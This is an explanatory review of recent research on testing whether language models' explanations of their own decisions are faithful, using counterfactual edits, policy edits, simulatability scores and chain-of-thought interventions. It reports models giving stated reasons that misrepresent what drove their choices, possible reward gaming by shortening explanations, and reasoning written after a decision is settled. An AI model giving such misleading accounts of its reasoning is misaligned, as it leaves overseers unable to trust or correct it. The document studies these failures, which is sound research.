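In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential change or left out a change that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. The change was influential in half of the cases, so a model that always or never mentioned it would receive only half of the available reward.

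Each change added either a random word to the question or someone's opinion after it, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The researchers trained separate versions of each model on each type of change. The table gives Phi-CCT for new examples from the two training datasets and for two datasets not used in training.

| Model and change | Familiar datasets: before → after | New datasets: before → after |
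|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama3.1-8B, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large. Cheah and colleagues say that the method generalizes well to new datasets, but that is true of only one of the four combinations, Qwen3-8B with added opinions, which is where the 0.691 comes from. For random words, both models ended up close to zero on the new datasets.

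Training on one type of change helped little with the other. The largest gain on familiar datasets was for Llama3.1-8B, from 0.048 to 0.178. The paper's text attributes the 0.178 to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions, and suggests that the model learned a general rule about disclosing influence. But the results table lists 0.178 for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and only 0.057 for the reverse. If the table is right, the results give little support for that interpretation.

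Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted change had altered their decision. On new examples from the datasets used in training, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for inserted random words, and from −0.05 to 0.59 for inserted opinions. But when asked for ordinary explanations, these models often still failed to mention the influence.

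Cheah and colleagues checked whether a model might game the reward by copying long stretches of the question to guarantee a mention, or by writing less to avoid unnecessary mentions. They found no significant increase in copying. Explanations did get shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the change, and the researchers acknowledge that this could remove context that a human overseer needs.

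Neither check tests whether a mention makes sense. In one example, inserting the word "tutorially" led a model to choose the answer that Remy needed to make sure some directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word, but it said that Remy would give the directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", which contradicts the answer.

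Before training, the researchers also recorded which changes influenced the models' decisions, and they did not update those labels as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models shifting their decisions to fit the old labels. The paper doesn't measure this shift, or whether the models became worse at the tasks. Training can improve this score considerably, but the results don't yet show that it produces honest explanations in general.

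### Testing "had X been different" claims

An agent can also say what it would have done in a different case. If the refund agent says, "Had you returned this within 30 days, I would have refunded it", the shop can rerun the case with the return at 30 days and at 31. The claim is right if the agent grants the refund at 30 days and refuses it at 31. A run at 5 days would be a weak test, because almost any time limit would allow a refund then.

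In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models ranging from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, for example by labelling a movie review positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible so that its answer would change, and classified the edited version. An edit succeeded if the answer changed.

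The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, after accounting for model family, task and prompt. Larger models' edits also fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

Asking the model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits smaller and increased their overlap with the human evidence, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful.

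A high success rate doesn't necessarily show that models know how they decide. Anyone who reads well can turn a positive review into a negative one, and most competent classifiers would then change their answer. A control could test each model's edits on a different model. If the edits changed that model's answers just as often, the success rate would be evidence of general skill rather than self-knowledge.

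### Editing the written policy

Researchers have also changed the rules while keeping the case the same. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) includes an early experiment of this kind. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions reduced its success rate from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. The researchers attribute the smaller drop on retail tasks to the retail rules being simpler and closer to common sense. A refund agent could likewise get most cases right without using R1.

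In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on five open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether cases from 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains complied with a given rule. The researchers then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". On average, verdicts changed in 5.3% of cases after deletion, 8.2% after replacement and 7.0% after negation.

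These figures may overstate how little the models relied on the rules. In most domains, half of the cases already complied with the rule, and a compliant case should usually stay compliant without it. Many of the rest were probably obvious violations. For the four general-purpose models, accuracy without the rule stayed within four points of the original 90% to 92%. A model could have learned the regulation in training, or guessed from details that suggest wrongdoing.

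Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and in these the models did follow the rule closely. But because the researchers chose the cases this way, deleting the rule always changes the verdict, so only the models' responses to replacing or negating the rule are new evidence.

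An edit is more informative when it has a clear correct answer. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) started with content that broke a policy and deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

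Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, similarly judged the same image under several policies, such as one for medical education and a stricter one for families. Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when a model correctly handles a change of policy on the same image.

| Model | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
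| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Newer general models may do better. The last row shows a small model that Song and colleagues trained on pairs of policies, one that blocks an image and one that allows it. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training with a similar aim, in which the developers edit the rules and recompute the correct label each time. This training seems promising because a model can't succeed by memorizing which content is usually bad.

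For the refund agent, the best edit would set R1's limit to a number that few shops use, such as 47 days. An agent that applies a 30-day limit out of habit would still refuse a 41-day-old return. The shop should also read the new explanation, since an agent could quote the 47-day limit correctly and still refuse the return.

### Factors nobody thought to change

These tests can only detect the influence of factors that the tester changes. Siegel and colleagues describe a search for hidden biases in eight language models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. The search found that gender, race and religion influenced decisions without appearing in the explanations, as did less expected factors such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. The influence of formality is similar to the refund agent's sensitivity to tone.

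Some influences come from outside the customer's case. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested retail agents on refund requests where the policy was ambiguous. With every model, agents denied the most requests when instructed to be direct and the fewest when instructed to be very helpful. An explanation that cited only the policy would leave out the effect of these instructions.

An agent's own earlier actions can also affect its decisions. In an example from *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), an agent sent two email addresses that it had permission to share, and then sent a restricted one. When the two earlier questions were about room numbers instead, it refused the same request for the restricted address under the same rule.

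Researchers can also find influence that isn't there. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested whether agents obey unsupported rules in notes left by earlier agents. In exploratory tests, agents asked for confirmation less often when such a rule was neutralized in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task template. In the planned test on new cases, the number of runs with a confirmation fell only from 126 to 119 out of 148, which could easily be chance. A shop that tries twenty changes and reports the one that seemed to matter could make the same mistake.

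### When two rules each suffice

Suppose a customer returns opened software after 41 days. R1 and R2 each require a refusal, and an agent that applies both rules cites both.

| Days since purchase | Software | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | opened | refuse |
| 20 | opened | refuse |
| 41 | sealed | refuse |
| 20 | sealed | refund |

Changing only the date doesn't reverse the refusal, because R2 still applies, so the test wrongly treats R1 as having had no effect. Changing only the seal produces the same error for R2. Philosophers call the refusal overdetermined, because either reason is enough to produce it. The test marks both reasons in the agent's accurate explanation as "mentioned only", and it would give a perfect score to an explanation that gave neither.

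Cheah and colleagues count a factor as influential only if changing it changes the decision, so their reward would penalize the accurate explanation here. This problem could be common when policies are long. Conversations in SafePyramid broke more than five rules on average, so correcting a single violation would usually leave the verdict unchanged. Li and colleagues avoided this by deleting all the broken rules at once.

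The shop can change both details, confirm that the agent gives a refund, and then restore each one on its own. If the agent refuses both times, either detail is enough to cause a refusal. The number of combinations to test grows quickly as details are added, and ten yes-or-no details have 1,024.

Even testing every combination may not show which reason the agent used. Suppose two agents each stop at the first reason to refuse, but one checks the date first and the other checks the seal first. They would make the same decisions, but only the first would have refused this customer because of R1. To tell them apart, the shop would need a log of the checks or evidence from inside the model.

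### Interactions, unnatural changes and chance

Factors can also matter only in combination. Suppose the agent refuses a customer who is angry and has returned three items that month, but ignores either fact alone. A tester who starts with a polite customer with no returns and adds one factor at a time would see no change and conclude that neither factor matters. Starting with the angry customer with three returns, the tester would find that removing either factor changes the decision, so the result depends on the starting case.

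A factor's influence can also vary from case to case. A customer's angry tone might decide whether the agent accepts a return at 32 days but make no difference at 200. A score averaged over many cases therefore depends on how many of them are close to the limit.

The changed case also has to make sense. Inserting words at random produces phrases such as "smilingly doing a shoot". In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural 5% of their insertions, after finding that many of the top 20% were still very unnatural. A changed date also has to match the rest of the case. If the order record shows 20 days but the customer's message still mentions "six weeks ago", the agent may refuse because of the contradiction.

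Parcalabescu and Frank describe another limitation, which Atanasova and colleagues themselves acknowledged. An inserted word can shift a model's attention to another part of the text, which then determines the answer. An explanation that mentions only that part isn't obviously wrong, even though the inserted word affected the answer.

Tone is particularly hard to change on its own, because an angry customer may also give different details or refuse to answer questions. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models the same tasks with different simulated users and found that performance varied with the user. In customer service, the conversations started from the same question and first reply, and the facts of the case stayed fixed. Simulating a conversation is more realistic than rewriting a single message, but each simulated user combined several traits, so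 a difference in outcome can't be attributed to tone alone.

Finally, an agent may decide differently even when the case is unchanged. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o succeeded on over 60% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. Some of this inconsistency came from the simulated customers, whose wording varied between attempts. A shop should run the original case several times before concluding that an edit changed the decision. It should also try a control edit, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, to see how often irrelevant changes alter the decision.

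### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's answers with its explanations, both of which are outputs, so a model could pass even if it used one internal process to decide and a different one to explain. In their view, passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also found that different tests gave different results for the same 11 models and five tasks.

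Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require editing the questions. It estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They present it as a step toward measuring faithfulness and don't claim that it does so yet.

Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that if changing an input changes a model's answer, the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context. An explanation can report this dependence or omit it. They add that examining a model's internals can also be unreliable. One method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activations detected unrelated features in many cases. They suggest that a reliable assessment may need evidence from both input changes and model internals.

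Their reply seems right about whether a factor influenced the decision. If politeness alone turns a refusal into a refund, the shop has learned what it most needs to know, whatever the mechanism. The reply is weaker on what the explanation mentions, since a model could name the right factor by guessing what usually matters in such cases. Parcalabescu and Frank also seem to concede too much by treating passing the test as necessary for faithfulness. The agent that cites both R1 and R2 in the opened-software case is faithful, but a test that changes one factor at a time would still mark it wrong.

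## Testing whether an explanation predicts other decisions

A manager who reads that the refund agent refused a return because of R1 will probably use that reason to guess how the agent will treat the next customer. Researchers can test whether explanations improve such guesses by showing an observer one of an agent's decisions and asking them to predict its decision in a similar case, first without the agent's explanation and then with it. How well the observer can predict the agent's decisions is called simulatability. Phi-CCT requires somebody to judge whether an explanation mentions a factor, but this test needs only the observer's predictions and the agent's actual decisions.

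### Accuracy gained and accuracy still available

Prediction accuracy means little without a baseline. If an agent grants 90% of refund requests, an observer who always predicts a refund will be right 90% of the time without reading anything. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the accuracy an explanation adds by the accuracy that was still available. They call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

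```
NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

An NSG of 1 means that observers predict perfectly once they have the explanation, and 0 means that the explanation doesn't change their accuracy. A negative score means that it misleads them more often than it helps. In each row below, observers who read the explanation are right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy without explanation | Points gained | Points available | NSG |
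|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 94% | −4 | 6 | −0.67 |

NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is very high. With 1,000 cases and a baseline of 98%, observers make only 20 errors, so correcting one of them raises NSG by 0.05.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-choice questions from seven datasets and explained each choice. Six datasets describe real or realistic people, and the questions were about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, and responses to a bank's marketing. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, each pairing an original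 case with a similar one.

For the six datasets about people, the researchers grouped numbers such as age into ranges, then chose as the nearby case another record that differed in at most two features. They also made sure the nearby records had a mix of correct answers. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, it produced an executive earning under $3,000 a month and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Moral Machines has no fixed features, so they generated its scenarios and paired ones that had the same types of people in different numbers.

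Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested, acted as observers. They predicted each tested model's other decisions twice, first after seeing the original case and the model's answer, then after also seeing its explanation. On average, explanations improved their predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
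|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG, at 36.5%. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but not among the commercial ones, so it is hard to guess how the newer models that have replaced them would score.

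Results also varied a lot between datasets. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on Moral Machines, which means its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

No observer could have predicted every answer, because a model sometimes answers the same question differently when it runs again. The researchers estimated that the highest possible NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which an observer would reach by always predicting the model's most common answer to each question. The explanations therefore produced less than half of the possible gain.

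### Where the gain comes from

Much of the gain may come from correcting the predictor models' tendency to expect changes that don't happen. When the tested model kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, and in practice it is one. But a firmly worded case for the original answer could have the same effect without identifying what caused that answer.

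A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. With Qwen3-32B as the predictor, wrong predictions of a change fell by 18.4 percentage points. If the tested models kept their answers in 70% of pairs, which is only an assumption, that drop would add about 12.9 points to overall accuracy (0.7 × 18.4). Overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points, so the predictor would have become slightly worse at predicting real changes. A useful control would be to tell predictors that small changes rarely matter and measure how much of the gain that sentence produces.

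NSG also depends on which model makes the predictions. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, an NSG of about 23%. Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of about 34%. Two NSG scores are therefore comparable only if the predictors were the same.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. They report rates of roughly 5% to 15%, highest for the smallest models. These rates include some cases the predictors would have gotten wrong even without the explanation, and leave out explanations that misled only three or four of the five.

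In one example from Moral Machines, a car can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, in effect citing the principle that staying on course is generally better than swerving toward people who were not in the car's path. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It would have continued both times if it had followed its stated principle, but both times it chose the option that killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same switch.

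Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results. Still, checking only the first answer against the stated principle would have missed the inconsistency.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned over $50,000. It gave her job as an executive as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. It then made the opposite prediction for a Black divorced woman with the same job. Because both race and marital status changed, this pair can't show which of them mattered.

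Such cases do not seem typical. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because the model has difficulty describing how it weighs relevant facts, not because it is trying to hide social bias. This is plausible for most failures, but an operator would still want to investigate the exceptions.

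### Explanations written by other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help observers simply because they contain sensible remarks about the case, whoever wrote them. They replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family (two for Gemini 3) and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

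| Tested family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, other family's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predict its decisions better than another model's explanations did, and the differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short time at the company, while Sonnet's focused on her low salary and junior position given her age and education. When the researchers changed her profile to show a higher degree and a longer time at the company, GPT-5.2's prediction changed and Sonnet's did not. All five predictors were right when they had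 the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outside observer can't get. This conclusion needs qualifying because the effect is small. Explanations from models in other families achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of a model's own explanations, so another model could supply nearly all the benefit.

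The remaining difference could also have other causes. Most of these models reason in writing before they answer, and a model's explanation can draw on that text. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that the Gemma models, which do not reason first, still had an advantage, though it was the smallest. The same learned associations may also shape both the decision and the explanation. A model that has learned to link short tenure with quitting will tend to use tenure when it predicts and mention it when it explains, without examining itself.

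More importantly, each outside model was explaining its own answer, not the tested model's, and had never seen any of the tested model's other decisions. A shop analyst who had read a thousand of the refund agent's decisions would know far more. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that an outsider could obtain the same information.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Would this change your answer?*, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They trained one version of each model on 23,944 examples about itself and another version on the same number of examples about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, and Karvonen and colleagues note that an earlier study of the same pair did find an advantage for self-prediction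 on simpler hint tests. They suggest that more training data might reveal one here too.

Some evidence also suggests that explanations help by giving the predictor information about the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three models on questions about short passages. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning about one question improved predictions of its answer to another question on the same passage by 24.0 percentage points. It also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. The reasoning may have pointed the predictor to the relevant part of the passage.

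Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, limit this problem by choosing related questions on which the predictor and the tested model disagree about the correct answer, so the predictor can't succeed just by solving the question. They trained models to write reasoning that makes the models' answers to related questions easier to predict. When questions contained planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the training raised a score for detecting the hint's influence by 35 points. On a broader range of related questions, it raised prediction accuracy by only 2 points. The two scores are calculated differently, but the contrast suggests that it is much easier to teach models to disclose one known influence than to describe how they decide in general.

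### Surprising decisions and human observers

Explanations seem to help much less when a model has done something odd. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

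The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain behavior of this kind, then gave the explanations to five predictor models, which judged whether particular edits would change the behavior. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. When the researchers trained the Qwen models on the results of such investigations, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

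Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ, and this seems right. A question about income lists a few familiar factors, and a model's real reasons are probably the sensible ones. Karvonen and colleagues selected unexpected behavior, where the sensible guess tends to fail. Their result is a poor estimate for an agent's decisions overall, but it may be a better one for the decisions that people complain about.

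Language models may also be poor substitutes for human observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, an NSG of about 5%. With 700 questions, that is roughly 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An explanation that makes a manager much more confident but hardly more accurate may do more harm than good.

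The participants' comments suggest how this happens. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant mistakenly thought it implied what GPT-4 would say about police officers. In the same study, a language model used as the observer made the same predictions as the participants only about 60% of the time, although there were just two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers, so their NSG figures may not apply to people.

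### The vanishing signal problem

NSG is partly a response to a weakness in older tests. Hint tests usually count only the cases where the hint changed the answer, so if hints change 1% of a model's answers, a test with 1,000 questions leaves just ten explanations to score. Tests that look for errors in written reasoning also have fewer cases to score as models make fewer errors. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. NSG should avoid it, because even a very capable model ought to change its answer when relevant facts change.

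Hints still change some models' answers. The hints that Hase and Potts used for training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 35% of general-knowledge questions, and a separate set of hints did so on 16%. But Karvonen and colleagues could not use the standard version of the test with a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, because that model rarely gave consistently wrong answers. NSG could also become less useful, because better predictors will leave fewer errors for explanations to correct, and scores will become noisier.

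In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". According to Karvonen and colleagues, in that card and the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activations to look for things the models had not put into words, such as awareness of being tested. Nobody knows the right answers to check these findings against, and Anthropic presented most of them cautiously. The findings also don't measure how well a model's stated reasons predict its decisions.

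### Objections to self-explanations and their tests

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), is much more skeptical about models' explanations of themselves. It argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models may offer coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, hallucination or a tendency to please the user.

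A positive NSG score shows that an explanation carries useful information even if the model has no insight into itself, so the argument about access matters less than it first appears. The finding that 5% to 15% of explanations mislead every predictor supports the worry about misleading reasons. NSG doesn't address the effect of asking for an explanation, because the tested models had to explain their decisions in both the original and the nearby case.

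Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models because testers overlook random variation between runs, trivial changes in wording can alter an answer, and edited inputs may be unnatural or let the model rely on prior knowledge. Mayne and colleagues address these objections at least partly. They estimated the effect of random variation for two models. They also tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen 3 32B, and NSG stayed between 26% and 30%, although the versions differed only in the role the model was told to play. Using existing records avoids unnatural edits but doesn't prevent the model from relying on prior knowledge. In four explanations, Gemini 3 Pro recognized the well-known diabetes dataset behind its question.

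The position paper proposes judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, and maintains that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. It sets simulatability aside in a footnote because the concept is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. This seems a mistake, because simulatability measures whether people can predict what an agent will do, which is often exactly what they need to know in order to act. That makes it one of the few existing measures that fit the paper's aim.

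### Predicting well from the wrong cause

An explanation can have a high NSG without naming the real cause. Suppose the refund agent refuses every angry customer, refunds every polite one and ignores the date, but always cites the 30-day limit in R1 as its reason. Late customers are usually angry, and customers within the limit are usually polite. The table shows 100 nearby cases in their usual proportions, and another 100 in which the tester has made every combination of tone and timing equally common.

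| Nearby case | Agent decides | Observer predicts from R1 | Usual mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days, angry | refuse | refuse | 45 | 25 |
| 20 days, polite | refund | refund | 45 | 25 |
| 41 days, polite | refund | refuse | 5 | 25 |
| 20 days, angry | refuse | refund | 5 | 25 |
| Correct predictions | | | 90 | 50 |

If observers were right 80% of the time without the explanation, the explanation would have an NSG of 0.5 in the usual mix, even though it named the wrong cause every time. In the even mix, an observer who relied on it would predict decisions no better than chance.

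Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An observer who believed the stated reason would have predicted perfectly until the show was moved.

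Taking nearby cases from existing records, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids impossible cases but tends to preserve such links between factors. Some factors are hard to separate realistically, such as being an executive and earning a high salary. Date and tone are easier to separate, because some polite customers do return items late, and a tester can deliberately include more of them.

An accurate explanation can also have an NSG of zero. If the agent follows R1 to R3 exactly and the observer has a copy of the rules, the observer can already predict every decision. An explanation that R1 caused a refusal would then be true but wouldn't improve the observer's predictions.

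### A test for the refund agent

The shop could start with 200 past decisions and the agent's explanation of each. For every decision, it would create several similar cases by changing one or two details, such as the date, the seal, the price or the customer's tone. It should include many cases in which relying on the date would lead to a different decision than relying on the tone, and run the agent several times on each case to find its usual decision.

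Staff would then predict those answers. All of them should have the written rules, because a manager would have them and because an explanation that only repeats the rules should earn no credit. One group would see only the original case and decision. A second group would also see the agent's explanation, and a third would instead see an explanation by a different language model that had read the same case and decision. If the third group predicted the answers as well as the second, the agent's explanation would be no more useful than the other model's.

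The shop should also report results separately for each detail it changed. If only 50 of 1,000 nearby cases involved a change of tone, observers could get all 50 wrong and still be right 95% of the time overall.

This plan works best if each request leads to a single decision, and most of the existing evidence comes from tasks like that. Mayne and colleagues used questions with two possible answers and described free text as an open problem. About 9% of the prompts Karvonen and colleagues usually used came from agent tasks, but their predictors judged only whether one behavior would become more or less common. A real refund request can involve looking up an order, asking questions and calling a manager. If the agent asks a different question when the customer's first message is angry, the two versions of the conversation may soon have little in common. Predicting a whole task is also much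 harder than predicting one step. If errors are independent, an observer who predicts 95% of steps correctly would get all ten steps of a task right only about 60% of the time.

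## Evidence from the reasoning text and the model's internals

Changing the refund agent's cases can show that tone affects its decisions, and a prediction test can show whether its explanations are useful, but neither method reveals what happens between the request and the refusal. Many agents write out their reasoning during that time, and every language model computes a huge number of intermediate values. Researchers can alter the written reasoning or the intermediate values partway through and see whether the decision changes.

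### Cutting short and editing the reasoning

Suppose the refund agent writes three sentences before it refuses a return: the customer bought the item 41 days ago, R1 sets a limit of 30 days, so the return is too late. A tester can stop the agent after the first sentence and ask for a decision, or change the limit in the second sentence to 60 days and let the agent continue. If the agent refuses every time, the written reasoning may have had no influence on the refusal.

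*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. In one test, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there. When they changed 24% to 20% in a problem that required finding 24% of 30%, the model continued from the wrong number and chose a different answer.

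The table shows four of the researchers' eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the average share of edits that changed the answer, across all the points where they made edits.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cut short | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
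| General exams (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues found that a language model relied on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without it. On logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer, but it did so from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Larger models depended less on their reasoning in most of the tasks.

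This suggests that a strong model would rely very little on written reasoning to compare 41 days with 30. But its stated reason could still be true. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning a model writes after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the conclusion without being faithful.

Newer models write much longer reasoning, and often settle on an answer well before they finish. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three open-weight models after every sentence of reasoning and measured their confidence in an answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often then questioned and rechecked the answer, but this rarely changed it.

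If the refund agent behaves the same way, it might write "let me check whether the exception for faulty goods applies" after it has in effect decided to refuse. A manager who read this would think the agent had considered the exception.

Scalena and colleagues also randomly changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. Their conclusion that the later text has little or no effect fits the 95% result, but not the 28% of answers that changed when they altered half of the later numbers. They excluded questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so their results may not apply to easy decisions like most refunds.

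### Why an edit can mislead the tester

If a model gives the same answer after a tester edits its reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia into the reasoning of nine models, using only problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". If the refund agent reads "R1's limit is 60 days", looks at the rules again and writes that the limit is 30, its reasoning has influenced the decision even though it still refuses the refund. The tester therefore has to read what the agent writes after the edit to tell whether it ignored the error or corrected it.

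A model may also have more than one route to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that such a model would appear to need none of its steps, even if it used them all. The same difficulty arises with a late return of opened software, where R1 and R2 each require a refusal.

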